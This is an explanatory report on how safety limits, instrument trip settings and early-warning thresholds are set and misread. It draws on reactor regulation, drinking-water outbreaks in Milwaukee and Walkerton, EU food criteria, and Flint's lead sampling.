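The 500 psi between normal operating pressure and the safety limit is divided much like the dairy's margin. The first 140 psi, up to the trip setting, leaves room for ordinary variation and minor upsets. The next 30 psi, up to the analytical limit, allows for instrument error. The remaining 330 psi allows for the pressure rise during the response, because control rods take time to drop into the core and the hot fuel keeps heating the water afterwards.

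This last part is large because the analysts assume severe conditions. The NRC explains the reasons for the model rules in a separate document, *Standard Technical Specifications Westinghouse Plants* (2005). Engineers size the cooling system's safety valves for a complete loss of electrical load in which the reactor does not trip directly, and they assume no help from several devices that would normally lower the pressure, including water sprays and power-operated relief valves. In a real upset, the pressure would usually stay well below the calculated peak.

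The safety limit itself comes from the strength of the equipment. Designers build the cooling system for an absolute pressure, measured from a vacuum, of 2,500 psi. One engineering code allows the vessel to exceed this by 10% for short periods, and another allows the pipes to exceed it by 20%. The NRC uses the stricter allowance, which gives a limit of 2,750 psi absolute, or 2,735 psi above atmospheric pressure.

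Before the plant first starts up, engineers test the unfueled system with water at 125% of the design pressure, so a sound new vessel has already withstood more than the safety limit. The NRC still warns that exceeding the limit may cause immediate failure, since a vessel in service may be older, colder or damaged.

### What the American rule requires

Every US power reactor's licence includes technical specifications, the limits within which it must run. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Technical specifications* (10 CFR 50.36) sets out what they must contain, including four categories that are relevant here.

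*Safety limits* protect the physical barriers that hold radioactivity in. If a plant exceeds one, the operator must shut the reactor down, notify the NRC, find the cause and record what it has done to prevent a repeat. The reactor may not restart until the NRC authorises it.

Under the NRC's model rules, a reactor that exceeds the pressure limit while running must be back below the limit and shut down within an hour, though it can remain hot. If it was already shut down, operators have five minutes to reduce the pressure. The time is shorter because metal is more brittle when it is cooler, which makes the same pressure more dangerous. The rules do not require operators to cool the reactor further, because rapid cooling would add to the stress on the vessel.

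The model rules also contain safety limits for the fuel. The temperature at the centre of the hottest fuel pellet must stay below about 5,080 °F (2,800 °C), and this limit falls as the fuel ages. Operators have no thermometer inside the pellet, so they rely on permitted combinations of power, water temperature and pressure as proxies. Analysts must show that staying within these combinations keeps the fuel intact.

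*Limiting safety system settings* are the points at which automatic protection acts. Under the rule, an operator must choose each setting so that the protection corrects the problem before the plant exceeds a safety limit. At Beaver Valley, the legal limit on the high-pressure trip, called the allowable value, is 2,379 psi, and technicians aim for 2,375 psi.

*Limiting conditions for operation* set the lowest equipment performance with which a plant may run. If a plant fails to meet one, the operator must shut it down or follow a permitted remedy until the plant meets the condition again. For example, the specifications may allow a certain number of days to repair a failed pump.

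*Surveillance requirements* are the tests, calibrations and inspections that show whether the plant is meeting the other requirements. The model rules include checks of instrument readings every 12 hours and allow an extension of a quarter of the interval, so a check can come up to 15 hours after the last one. If a test fails, the plant has failed to meet the associated limiting condition. The same applies if staff learn of a fault between tests, so an operator cannot wait for the next scheduled test before acting.

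### Calculating a trip setting

Accident analysts give the instrument engineers a fixed number, here 2,405 psi, and assume that the trip has begun by then. The engineers have to choose a setting low enough that the trip really will begin by then, even when the instruments read low. They subtract the combined error from the analytical limit:

highest trip setting = analytical limit − combined instrument error

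Each pressure channel has a sensor in the plant and a rack of electronics that compares its signal with the setting. Both can be slightly wrong after calibration, drift afterwards, or respond to changes in room temperature. Adding up the largest plausible value of every error would be very cautious, because independent errors rarely all reach their maximum in the same direction at once. Engineers therefore square the independent errors, add the squares and take the square root. They treat a *bias*, an error that always pushes the reading the same way, differently, and simply add it on:

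combined error = √(e₁² + e₂² + … + eₙ²) + bias

Westinghouse keeps most of Beaver Valley's individual error figures secret, so the values below are illustrative, except the 4 psi for calibrating the electronics.

| Source of error | Size | Square |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor calibration (4 psi, plus 2 for the test gauge) | 6 psi | 36 |
| Sensor drift (6 psi, plus 2 for the test gauge) | 8 psi | 64 |
| Effect of temperature on the sensor | 10 psi | 100 |
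| Calibration of the electronics | 4 psi | 16 |
| Drift of the electronics | 3 psi | 9 |
| Total | | 225 |

The square root of 225 is 15. If there is also a bias of 5 psi, the combined error is 20 psi and the highest acceptable setting is 2,405 − 20 = 2,385 psi. The plant's actual setting of 2,375 psi would be 10 psi below that. Plain addition would give a combined error of 31 + 5 = 36 psi and a highest acceptable setting of 2,369 psi, so 2,375 psi would be too high.

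The test gauge appears twice in the table because technicians use the same gauge to calibrate the sensor and to measure its drift. Squaring only works for independent errors, and an error in the gauge affects both results, so Reagan and colleagues add the gauge error to each before squaring.

The method also needs a definition of "largest plausible". The NRC's *Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2021) endorses an industry standard that requires bounds containing each random error 95% of the time, with 95% confidence that the data justify those bounds. For a normal distribution, that is roughly two standard deviations, which Arnholt's *Instrument Setpoint Methodology Topical Report* (2011) uses for a small reactor design. If there are too few data to calculate the bounds statistically, engineers must use a bounding estimate and document their reasons.

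Drift is the hardest error to estimate. In an NRC example, a sensor's maker promises that it will drift by no more than 0.25% of its range in six months, and the plant calibrates it every 24 months. If the drift continues in one direction, the total could reach 1%. If each six-month drift is independent of the last, the square-root method gives 0.5%. On Beaver Valley's 800 psi range, those totals are 8 psi and 4 psi. Engineers and regulators have argued over which to use, and they can settle the question only with records of how real sensors drift.

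A bad estimate can invalidate the whole calculation. *Regulatory Positions on Safety Related Setpoints and Instrumentation* (2000), a paper for the Canadian Nuclear Society's annual conference, describes how an inspector in August 1999 checked twelve transmitters that trip a reactor when the water in its steam generators reaches the wrong level. After two years of operation, half had drifted outside their specification, and some were beyond the values in the accident analysis. The plant's calibration interval was no longer valid because it rested on a false assumption about drift.

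Technicians check for this kind of problem by recording the setting they find before they correct it. Under a 2006 NRC position, they must evaluate the instrument immediately if the setting has moved beyond a set tolerance in either direction, including the safe one. The tolerance works like the limits on a control chart that tracks the instrument. A trip setting that has drifted down to 2,365 psi would still protect the reactor, but the instrument is not behaving as the engineers assumed.

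### Where the reactor scheme does not fit

A reactor can fail to meet a limiting condition while its pressure, temperature and power are all normal. If an emergency cooling pump breaks down, none of these measurements moves closer to a safety limit, but the plant has less protection if something else goes wrong. The same is true of a waterworks with a broken backup doser and a normal chlorine residual. Critical and operational limits, as defined for a measured process, do not describe these cases well, because the condition concerns whether equipment is available.

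The time allowed reflects the difference. If the specifications provide no other remedy, the NRC's model rules give the plant's operator an hour to begin shutting down, 7 hours to stop the reactor and 37 to cool it fully. The slower pace lets staff warn the grid operator and protects the equipment from sudden temperature changes. If staff complete the repair in the meantime, they can keep the plant running without asking permission.

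Some plants can take longer to make repairs if a calculation of the overall risk supports it, but never more than 30 days, according to the NRC's *General Electric Advanced Technology Manual*, a training text. They must redo the calculation if other equipment fails, so the time limit for one pump depends on what else is working.

The category covers not only equipment but also the process variables that the accident analysis starts from, such as the normal range of pressure, temperature and flow. The limits on these variables are ordinary operational limits.

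An automatic trip stops the reactor, as a breach of a critical limit would, but it does so 360 psi below the safety limit, while the barriers are still sound. Its purpose makes it an inner limit, despite the drastic response. Under 10 CFR 50.36, the operator does not need the Commission's authorisation to restart after a trip that worked properly.

A dairy's valve can act at the critical limit itself because the milk can be reheated, but a reactor's automatic action has to come earlier because escaped radioactivity can't be recovered. ISA (2000), guidance from an instrumentation engineers' society, likewise argues for setting an operational limit far enough inside the design safety limit that even the most severe transient won't breach the safety limit.

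### The rule for advanced reactors

Part 53, a newer set of US regulations for advanced reactors, has a different list. Its section *Maintaining capabilities and availability of structures, systems, and components* (10 CFR 53.710) keeps limiting conditions for operation and surveillance requirements in nearly the same words. An operator that fails to meet a limiting condition must still shut down or follow a permitted remedy.

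The section requires limits on the amount of radioactive material in the reactor and its supporting systems, and "operating limits" that, if exceeded, could lead to the failure of a required safety function. It also requires controls on equipment that matters to safety but falls outside the most strictly regulated class. It does not have separate categories for safety limits and automatic protection settings.

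One likely reason is that the older safety limits suit reactors with familiar barriers, such as metal-clad fuel inside a pressure vessel, whereas advanced designs may confine radioactivity in other ways. A limit on the inventory works for any design, because a plant cannot release more than it holds.

The new operating limits are harder to classify. Their name suggests an inner limit, but a breach could mean the loss of a safety function, which is closer to what a critical limit means. Section 53.710 also lacks the older rule's explicit ban on restarting without authorisation after a breach, so the name and the prescribed response both indicate the type of limit less clearly than they did under the older rule.

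### The cost of a wide margin

Needless shutdowns reduce electricity output, wear out equipment and put demands on the safety systems. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island led to an unusually clear test of the trade-off. A relief valve had stuck open and let cooling water escape, so operators of reactors by the same maker, Babcock & Wilcox, made changes to keep such valves from opening. They raised the pressure at which the valve opened from 2,255 to 2,450 psi, lowered the pressure that triggered an automatic shutdown, or trip, from 2,355 to 2,300 psi, and added an automatic trip whenever the turbine stopped with the reactor above 20% power.

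The valves opened less often, but the reactors lost much of their ability to keep running through small upsets. Before 1979, these plants could often do so by reducing power automatically, and one station had done it 47 times in five and a half years. The B&W Owners Group (1985), which represented the operators, found that trips from comparable causes had doubled on average after the changes.

The group asked the NRC to let its members raise the trip setting back to 2,355 psi. If pressure rose slowly, by 1 or 2 psi a second, the extra 55 psi would give operators another 30 to 60 seconds to find the fault. The group reviewed 47 high-pressure trips and judged that operators would have had a good chance of avoiding 12 of them. It counted another 12 as avoidable if the plants also stopped tripping automatically when a turbine failed at low power. Without those 24, the average would have been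 4.6 trips per plant per year instead of 5.3. The group projected about 10% fewer trips.

It estimated that the higher setting would reduce safety very little. By its calculation, the relief valve would open in about 1 of every 100,000 high-pressure trips, and the plants had experienced only about 65 such trips in five years. Other causes, mainly deliberate action by operators, opened the valve thousands of times more often.

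The operators had a financial interest in this answer, and some of the evidence is weak. All three changes happened at about the same time, so the doubling cannot be attributed to the 55 psi alone. The group admitted that nobody could tell from past records which trips an operator would have prevented. The figure of 1 in 100,000 comes from a computer simulation, since 65 trips are far too few to measure anything so rare. An earlier study had put the chance about 20 times higher, at about 1 in 4,500, but that is still well within the NRC's requirement that fewer than 5% of high-pressure trips open the valve. The case for restoring the old setting was reasonable, though the evidence of a benefit was weaker than the evidence that the added risk was small.

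Plants can also reduce needless trips without moving the setting. Many protection systems use several channels and act only when enough of them agree, such as two out of three. If each of three channels has a 1% chance of a false signal at a given moment, and the channels are independent, the chance that at least two give false signals together is about 0.03%. A two-out-of-three system also still works if one channel fails to respond. But the arrangement depends on the channels failing separately, and in 1999 the inspector found six of twelve transmitters out of specification at once.

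## What does an early-warning indicator show, and where is its threshold put?

The threshold for an early-warning indicator can be set at a level where crossing it is often a false alarm, provided that it catches enough of the real problems. This is because a needless inquiry may take only a few hours of someone's time, whereas a needless reactor shutdown is expensive.

A useful indicator changes early enough for people to act and is linked closely enough to the hazard for the change to be informative. Someone must also have a duty to respond, a condition that is easy to overlook. In spring 1993 a parasite in the drinking water made much of Milwaukee ill. According to the National Academies' *Lessons from Waterborne Disease Outbreaks*, complaints to the water utility had risen strikingly before anyone recognised the outbreak, but there was no system for analysing them.

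### How often is an alarm real?

An indicator's *sensitivity* is the share of dangerous periods in which it sets off the alarm. Its *false-alarm rate* is the share of safe periods in which it does so. The *base rate* is the share of all periods that are dangerous.

Suppose that a waterworks checks an indicator once a week and that 1% of weeks are dangerous. The indicator sets off the alarm in 90% of dangerous weeks and 5% of safe ones. On average, 1,000 weeks would look like this:

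| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous weeks | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Safe weeks | 49.5 | 940.5 | 990 |
| All weeks | 58.5 | 941.5 | 1,000 |

Only 9 of the 58.5 alarms are real, or about 15%. The general formula is:

chance that an alarm is real = s × b / (s × b + f × (1 − b))

Here s is the sensitivity, f is the false-alarm rate and b is the base rate. Most alarms are false because safe weeks outnumber dangerous ones by 99 to 1, so even a low false-alarm rate produces many false alarms. The indicator is still informative, because an alarm raises the chance of danger from 1% to 15% and a week without one lowers it to about 0.1%.

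The share of this instrument's alarms that are real depends on how common dangerous weeks are where it is used. That share would be 67% in a place where 10% of weeks were dangerous, but less than 2% where only 0.1% were.

Because most of these alarms are false, the usual response to an indicator is to check again. Suppose the works follows each alarm with a second test that has the same error rates and fails for unrelated reasons. The second test would confirm about 8 of the 9 real alarms but only 2.5 of the 49.5 false ones, so 77% of confirmed alarms would be real. However, both tests would raise the alarm in only 81% of dangerous weeks.

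### The cost of each mistake

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error and increases the other. The middle row below repeats the example, and the other rows show what a lower or higher threshold might do.

| Threshold | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate | Alarms in 1,000 weeks | Dangers missed | Chance an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 98% | 20% | 208 | 0.2 | 5% |
| Middle | 90% | 5% | 58.5 | 1 | 15% |
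| High | 60% | 0.5% | 11 | 4 | 55% |

To choose between them, the works needs to know what each mistake costs:

total cost = alarms × cost of an inquiry + missed dangers × cost of a missed danger

If one missed danger is as bad as 10 inquiries, the high threshold has the lowest total burden, equal to 51 inquiries. If a missed danger is as bad as 100 inquiries, the middle threshold has the lowest, at about 159. If it is as bad as 1,000, the low threshold has the lowest, at about 408, even though 95% of its alarms are false.

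For a single reading, the rule is simpler. An inquiry is worthwhile if

chance of danger > cost of the inquiry / harm the inquiry would prevent

If the harm a works could prevent is 100 times as great as the burden of an inquiry, it should therefore investigate any reading that implies more than a 1% chance of danger. This assumes that the inquiry would find the problem in time. If it would do so only half the time, the threshold would rise to 2%.

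People rarely know these costs and probabilities well, and after 19 false alarms staff may ignore the twentieth alarm. The calculation still shows that a high proportion of false alarms does not by itself make a threshold wrong.

### *E. coli* in drinking water

The bacterium *Escherichia coli* lives in the guts of people and other warm-blooded animals. Most strains are harmless, but finding any in treated water shows that faeces have probably got in, perhaps with germs that cause disease. A gram of faeces can contain up to a billion *E. coli*, so testing for it can detect heavily diluted sewage. *A review of microbial indicators of faecal contamination* (Farkas, Battersby and Allen, 2025), written for the UK's Drinking Water Inspectorate, compares national rules. Every set it covers requires treated water to contain no *E. coli* in a 100 mL sample.

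*E. coli* usually dies fairly soon in water, so a positive result points to recent contamination. Spores of another gut bacterium, *Clostridium perfringens*, last much longer and can reveal older contamination, but not when it happened. *E. coli* is less reliable in warm climates, where some strains grow in soil and water. Nowicki, deLaurent and colleagues used genome sequencing to study its link with recent contamination in rural water supplies in *The utility of Escherichia coli as a contamination indicator*. They found that health risk was difficult to judge from single samples, especially in homes.

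WHO recommends *E. coli* for verification and lists it as "not applicable" to operational monitoring because a laboratory needs more than 18 hours to grow the bacteria. WHO once assumed in its guidelines that the same organism could reveal faecal pollution and show how well treatment was working, but it now recommends different organisms for these purposes.

Faster methods have other weaknesses. Farkas and colleagues describe flow cytometry, which counts cells as they pass through a beam of light. It is quick but counts all microbes, not just those from faeces. Genetic tests can identify the source of faecal pollution on the same day but cannot show whether the microbes are alive. Fluorescence sensors can give continuous readings but perform poorly when contamination is low, as it should be in treated water.

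Delays outside the laboratory can matter more. In Walkerton, Ontario, contamination probably entered the water supply between 12 and 14 May 2000. Staff took routine samples on 15 May, and the laboratory phoned the utility's manager on 17 May to report *E. coli*. It did not tell the health authorities, because Ontario expected but did not legally require laboratories to report bad results to them. The manager did not tell them either, and they did not advise residents to boil their water until 21 May. Seven people died and about 2,300 fell ill.

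A negative *E. coli* result can also be misleading, because ordinary doses of chlorine kill *E. coli* but not the parasite *Cryptosporidium*. *Surveillance for Waterborne-Disease Outbreaks* (Kramer, Herwaldt and colleagues) gives the C.t needed to inactivate 99% of the parasites at 25 °C as 7,200 mg·min/L, 480 times the limit of 15 for ordinary germs. Reaching that C.t with a chlorine residual of 0.5 mg/L would take ten days.

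The same survey allows a rough estimate of sensitivity. Kramer and colleagues collected reports of US outbreaks in 1993 and 1994. In most of these outbreaks, investigators had tested the water for coliforms, the wider group of bacteria that includes *E. coli*.

| Type of outbreak | Outbreaks with tests | Tests found coliforms | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bacteria or unknown cause | 12 | 11 | 92% |
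| Parasites, untreated water | 3 | 3 | 100% |
| Parasites, chlorinated water | 6 | 2 | 33% |

The numbers are small, and the investigators took many of their samples after people had fallen ill, so coliforms are probably a worse early warning than the table suggests. But the difference is what one would expect if chlorine killed the indicator and left the parasite alive.

### Milwaukee, 1993

Milwaukee's two treatment plants took water from Lake Michigan, then chlorinated and filtered it. Coliform tests at both were negative throughout the outbreak. Turbidity did give a warning. These are the highest readings in treated water at the southern plant, as the National Academies chapter reports them:

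| Date | Turbidity |
|---|---|
| January 1983 to January 1993 | Never above 0.4 NTU |
| 18 March 1993 | 0.35 NTU |
| 23 March to 1 April | At least 0.45 NTU every day |
| 28 and 30 March | 1.7 NTU |
| 5 April | 1.5 NTU |

The parasite was already in the water. Investigators found it in ice that a local manufacturer had made on 25 March. They also traced people who fell ill after visiting the city for less than two days, and inferred from their arrival dates that the water was contaminated from 24 March to 5 April.

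The city instead learned of the problem on 5 April, when the health department heard that many people were missing work and school with diarrhoea. Laboratories found *Cryptosporidium* in patients' stools on 7 April, and that evening the mayor advised residents to boil their water. From a telephone survey, the investigators estimated that 403,000 people had fallen ill. They attributed 69 deaths to the outbreak, mostly among people with AIDS.

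The water had met every state and federal standard. The turbidity rule required 95% of a month's daily measurements to be no higher than 1.0 NTU. The plant took a reading every eight hours, or 93 in March, so four of them could have exceeded 1.0 without breaking the rule. A rule based on a whole month's readings can miss a few dangerous days. Staff also had no reason to treat the rise as an emergency, because people in the industry did not generally regard turbidity as a sign of parasites. *A massive outbreak in Milwaukee of cryptosporidium infection* (1994), the original study, concluded that the water standards and the testing of patients were both inadequate to detect the outbreak.

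An indicator threshold of 0.4 NTU would have set off an alarm on 23 March, 15 days before the advice to boil water, and would have caused no false alarms at that plant in the previous ten years. That threshold is chosen with hindsight, but the costs also favoured a low one. Corso, Kramer and colleagues (2003), in *Costs of Illness in the 1993 Waterborne Cryptosporidium Outbreak, Milwaukee, Wisconsin*, put the medical costs and lost productivity at $96.2 million. The northern plant could supply the whole city by itself, so closing the southern one to investigate need not have left anyone without water. If a closure had cost $100,000 (an invented figure) and prevented all the illness, it would have been worthwhile if the chance of danger was at least about 1 in 960.

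Outbreaks in other cities show that treated water can make people ill even when its turbidity is low. An outbreak of the same disease around Las Vegas lasted about seven months, while the average turbidity of treated water stayed below 0.1 NTU. Investigators identified the water as the source only after the outbreak had ended. In Carrollton, Georgia, an estimated 13,000 people fell ill in 1987, although turbidity in the treated water was not high.

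In Washington, DC, by contrast, investigators found no increase in illness after the filters failed, even though turbidity reached 9.0 NTU, more than five times Milwaukee's peak. The high turbidity correctly indicated the filter failure, but the US public health agency, the CDC, thought that the river water had probably contained few or no parasites at the time.

*Dose-response relationships for environmentally mediated infectious disease transmission models* describes turbidity as poorly correlated with germs in general, but as a much better predictor of them when the same event raises both. A rise in turbidity is therefore a good reason to investigate, but clear water isn't necessarily safe.

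Before the outbreak, Milwaukee had used turbidity as little more than a measure of the water's appearance. Afterward, the city installed continuous turbidity monitors on every filter, with alarms that automatically shut the filter down when turbidity reached a set level.

### Process and product in European food law

The European Union's Regulation 2073/2005 sets two kinds of microbiological limit for food. A *food safety criterion* defines whether a batch is acceptable for sale. A *process hygiene criterion* shows whether production is working acceptably, and does not apply to food already on the market.

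Chicken has both kinds of criterion for *Salmonella*. Slaughterhouses test samples of neck skin and look at the last 50 results together. If more than five are positive, the business must improve hygiene at slaughter and review its process controls, the origin of the birds and the precautions on the farms, but it does not have to recall the meat. The food safety criterion covers two types of *Salmonella* that often infect people. If any of five samples from a batch of fresh chicken contains either type, the business must withdraw the batch from sale or recall it. If the meat has not yet reached the shops, another business may be able to treat it to remove the hazard.

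The allowance of five positives out of 50 balances the two errors described earlier. If each sample has a 5% chance of being positive, the slaughterhouse will fail about 4% of the time. If the chance is 20%, it will fail about 95% of the time. The test separates good slaughterhouses from bad ones fairly well, though it gives little information about any particular bird.

Tests of finished food can easily miss contamination, including the stricter-looking test on the product. If 10% of the portions in a batch are contaminated, there is a 59% chance (0.9^5) that five samples will all miss it.

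In the rules for raw-milk cheese, the two kinds of limit are linked. The process hygiene criterion covers staphylococci, bacteria that can produce a toxin. If a sample contains more than 100,000 per gram, the producer must test the batch for the toxin, and any toxin makes the batch unacceptable under the food safety criterion. The limit on the bacterial count is an indicator threshold in the full sense, because crossing it triggers a test that determines whether the cheese is safe. The limit on the *Salmonella* count is closer to an operational limit, since the business must improve its process when the limit is crossed, but the results arrive too late to change how it handled those birds.

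### Coloured bands for reactors

The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, introduced its Reactor Oversight Process in 2000. Plants report a set of performance indicators every quarter, and the NRC assigns each a colour. One indicator counts unplanned shutdowns over the previous four quarters, adjusted for how long the reactor ran:

rate = unplanned shutdowns × 7,000 / hours of operation

A reactor that runs for 80% of a year operates for about 7,000 hours, so the number of shutdowns per 7,000 operating hours is roughly the number per year.

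| Rate | Colour | What it indicates | Usual response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 3 | Green | Performance in the expected range | Routine inspection |
| Above 3, up to 6 | White | Performance outside the expected range, with safety objectives still met | Extra inspection of the causes and the operator's remedy |
| Above 6, up to 25 | Yellow | A small reduction in the safety margin | A broader inspection, including whether the problem extends further |
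| Above 25 | Red | A significant reduction in the safety margin | An extensive inspection of the plant, and possibly formal orders |

The response also depends on the plant's other indicators and on what inspectors find. Even a red result does not automatically shut the reactor down. The NRC has a separate category for plants whose overall performance is unacceptable, and does not allow them to run. The boundaries between colours are therefore indicator thresholds, unlike the safety limits that require a shutdown.

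The NRC set the boundary between green and white from the industry's record in the 1990s, so that it would pick out unusual plants as a control chart picks out unusual readings. It based the higher boundaries on calculations of how much extra shutdowns would raise the risk of core damage. A white rating therefore means that a plant differs from its peers, while yellow and red reflect estimated danger. The standard has also risen as the industry has improved. Under the current boundaries, the Babcock & Wilcox reactors that averaged 5.3 trips a year in the 1980s would have been rated white.

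The colours are noisy because they depend on small numbers of shutdowns. A reactor with three shutdowns in 8,000 hours has a rate of 2.6 per 7,000 hours and is green, while one with four has a rate of 3.5 and is white. If 100 reactors had shutdowns at random, averaging one each per 7,000 hours, about two would have four or more in a given year and turn white by chance. A reactor whose true average had risen to five would still be green about a quarter of the time. Evidence this noisy justifies an extra inspection but not closing the plant.

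The indicators also cover only some of the ways a reactor can become dangerous. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking boric acid had eaten through the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only its thin stainless-steel lining. The plant's performance indicators were green, and none of them measured corrosion of the lid.

### Checking a threshold against what happened later

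The direct way to verify a threshold is to record every alarm and every harmful outcome, then count how many outcomes had a warning and how many alarms had no outcome. This works best when the outcome is common. *The Elderly and Waterborne Cryptosporidium Infection* (Naumova, Egorov and colleagues, 2003) compared water turbidity in Milwaukee with older people's hospital visits for stomach illness. During the Cryptosporidium outbreak, visits followed turbidity by five to six days, which fits the time the parasite takes to cause symptoms. That match makes coincidence less likely, but one outbreak cannot show how often turbidity would give a false alarm.

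Records of disasters are a biased source for that question. Investigators search the weeks before an outbreak for unusual readings, but may not examine similar readings that led to nothing. The Milwaukee investigators later looked at ten years of data from Wisconsin's water plants and found that turbidity often rose on Lake Michigan between February and April. Those rises may not have been harmless, since Kramer and colleagues warn that an unknown number of outbreaks go unrecognised. Health workers noticed the Las Vegas outbreak partly because Nevada required doctors to report the disease and many people with AIDS, who become seriously ill from it, lived in the area.

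When an outcome is rare, there are too few cases to estimate an indicator's sensitivity precisely. Coliform tests were positive in five of the nine parasite outbreaks in Kramer's survey, a sensitivity of 56%. With nine cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 21% to 86%, so the data fit both a poor indicator and a good one. Reactor accidents are much rarer. If core damage happened once in every 10,000 years of reactor operation, a fleet of 100 reactors would have about one case per century.

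Regulators can use near misses instead of accidents, which gives them many more cases. The NRC, for example, estimates how close individual events at reactors came to damaging the core. However, these estimates are calculated rather than observed, and a model that omits a cause of accidents will also omit the near misses from that cause. The corrosion of the reactor lid at Davis-Besse is the kind of problem that can be left out in this way.

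A successful warning also prevents the harm that would have shown it was right. If Milwaukee had closed its southern plant on 23 March, few people might have fallen ill, and the closure might have been judged a false alarm. Reviewers therefore need to know what the inquiry found, such as a failed filter or parasites in the water, as well as whether anyone was harmed.

### When people are rewarded for the indicator

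All these checks rely on the link between indicator and hazard staying the same. That link may change if people's pay, promotion or reputation depends on the reading. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control, which is now known as Goodhart's law.

For example, the government set ambulance services in England a target of reaching 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood reported in 2006 that some services had recorded suspiciously many arrivals just inside eight minutes and very few just outside, and that some had altered their times. Response times did improve in many places, so the target partly worked, but the records became a less reliable measure of response times.

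People can also improve an indicator's value without falsifying anything. A water company could take its samples close to the treatment works, where contamination from leaking pipes is less likely. The nuclear industry raised the concern that if manual shutdowns were counted, a reactor operator worried about a white rating might hesitate to shut down by hand, which would keep the count low but make the plant more dangerous. A refinery's low injury rate can also hide the risk of an explosion.

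People sometimes falsify records even when they aren't rewarded for it. At Walkerton, staff entered chlorine readings of 0.5 or 0.75 mg/L for almost every day without measuring anything, and sometimes took samples near their workshop instead of travelling to the wells named on the labels. The account of the case suggests they did this for convenience, not for bonuses. Because the chlorine readings were made up, they could not have warned anyone of a problem, wherever the threshold was set.

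WHO recommends that different organisations supply water and oversee its quality, because combining the two roles creates a conflict of interest. The checks must also cover periods without a recorded alarm. Suppose that staff at the waterworks in the first example ignored a third of all alarms, real and false alike, and did not record them. Recorded alarms would fall from 58.5 to 39 in 1,000 weeks, and about 15% of them would be real, as before. An auditor who reviewed only the recorded alarms would find nothing wrong, although the number of missed dangers would have risen from one to four.

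## What happens when one kind of limit is taken for another?

In Flint, Michigan, officials used a figure meant to trigger treatment of the water supply as evidence that the water was safe. Operators at a refinery in Texas City routinely exceeded the liquid level set in their instructions. In 2020 many banks avoided using a capital reserve that regulators had created for bad years. In each case, people knew the limit but misjudged what it meant to cross it or stay within it.

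### Where the lead action level comes from

Most lead in tap water comes from the plumbing rather than the river. It enters from solder, taps and especially lead service lines, the pipes that connect houses to the water main, so neighbouring houses can have very different lead levels. Suppliers reduce it with corrosion control, usually by adding chemicals that stop the water from corroding the pipes.

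In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) replaced its lead standard of 50 parts per billion (ppb) with the Lead and Copper Rule. According to EPA, the old standard had applied where water entered the distribution pipes. The new rule set a health goal of zero, because there is no known safe level of lead, and a separate *action level* of 15 ppb at the tap. EPA describes the action level as "not a health-based number" in its *National Primary Drinking Water Regulations for Lead and Copper* (2024).

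EPA based the lead action level of 15 parts per billion on records of what treatment could achieve. It looked at 50 medium-sized water systems, 11 of which had lead service lines, and chose a value that it considered generally representative of effective corrosion control. It accepted that some well-run systems would not get lead down to that level. The sample was small, and the systems in it were not yet trying to minimize lead.

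EPA needed such a number because finding the best treatment for a system takes a detailed study, and there were too few experts to study every small system. Under the 1991 rule, a supplier serving 50,000 people or fewer could skip the study if its lead level was at or below 15 ppb. Larger suppliers had to do the study unless their lead level was already below about 5 ppb, the lowest level laboratories could measure reliably.

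A supplier that exceeds the action level must inform the public and install or improve corrosion control. It does not have to turn off the water, and it complies with the rule as long as it takes these steps. In this report's terms, the 15 ppb action level is an indicator threshold for poor corrosion control that triggers a compulsory response.

### Calculating the 90th percentile

Suppliers compare the action level with the 90th percentile of their samples, not with each sample. J. J. Keller's *§141.80 General requirements* reproduces the method. The supplier lists the results from lowest to highest, numbers them from 1, and finds the position of the result that counts:

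position = 0.9 × number of samples

With 100 samples, the 90th percentile is the 90th-lowest result, so the supplier exceeds the action level if more than ten samples are above 15 ppb. It doesn't matter how far above 15 ppb they are. If ten homes had 1,000 ppb and the other ninety had 5 ppb, the 90th percentile would be 5 ppb.

The 90th percentile of lead readings is a reasonable measure of treatment across a whole town. EPA rejected using the maximum because readings vary so much that a single high one may reflect one house's plumbing. But people in the worst tenth of homes can't use the percentile to decide whether to drink their water, because it doesn't show how high their readings are.

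### Flint's 71 samples

Flint began taking its water from the Flint River in April 2014, to save money, and did not add corrosion-control chemicals. In the first half of 2015 the city collected 71 samples for its lead test. SAS's *Quantiles and the Flint water crisis* (2017) lists them all. These are the ten highest:

| Position | 62 | 63 | 64 | 65 | 66 | 67 | 68 | 69 | 70 | 71 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
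| Lead (ppb) | 11 | 13 | 18 | 20 | 21 | 22 | 29 | 43 | 43 | 104 |

The calculation gives 0.9 × 71 = 63.9. The nearest result is the 64th, at 18 ppb, so Flint was over the action level. Eight of the 71 samples, or 11%, were above 15 ppb.

The Michigan Department of Environmental Quality then told the city to drop two samples, those at 104 and 20 ppb. That left 69, of which 6, or 9%, were above 15 ppb. The position became 0.9 × 69 = 62.1, and the 62nd result was 11 ppb. Published figures for the reduced sample vary slightly depending on how fractions are treated. Langkjær-Bain gives 12 ppb in *The murky tale of Flint's deceptive water data* and SAS gives 13, but all three figures are below 15.

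Dropping one sample might have been enough to bring Flint's result below the 15 ppb action level. The lead rule multiplies the number of samples by 0.9 to find which result counts, counting up from the lowest. For 70 samples that is the 63rd, which was 13 ppb. Michigan Public's *How dropping two of Flint's lead test numbers changed things* (2015) instead gives 15.5 ppb for 70 samples, which matches the average of the 63rd and 64th results.

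The state said it deleted the 104 ppb reading because it came from LeeAnne Walters's home, which had a water filter, and the 20 ppb reading because it came from a business, whereas the rule calls for samples from high-risk homes. But a filter should reduce lead, so such a high reading in a home with one was a reason to worry more. The state also applied the sampling rules selectively. Langkjær-Bain reports that the city did not know which homes had lead pipes, so it could not have targeted them as the rule required. The city also told residents to run their taps for five minutes before letting the water stand overnight, and gave them narrow-necked bottles that they could fill only from a slow tap. Both practices probably lower the reading, though a Chicago study of flushing found a difference too small to be statistically significant.

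Even without the two deleted samples, the data could not show that Flint was below the action level. SAS calculated a 95% confidence interval of 8 to 43 ppb for the 90th percentile of the remaining 69 samples.

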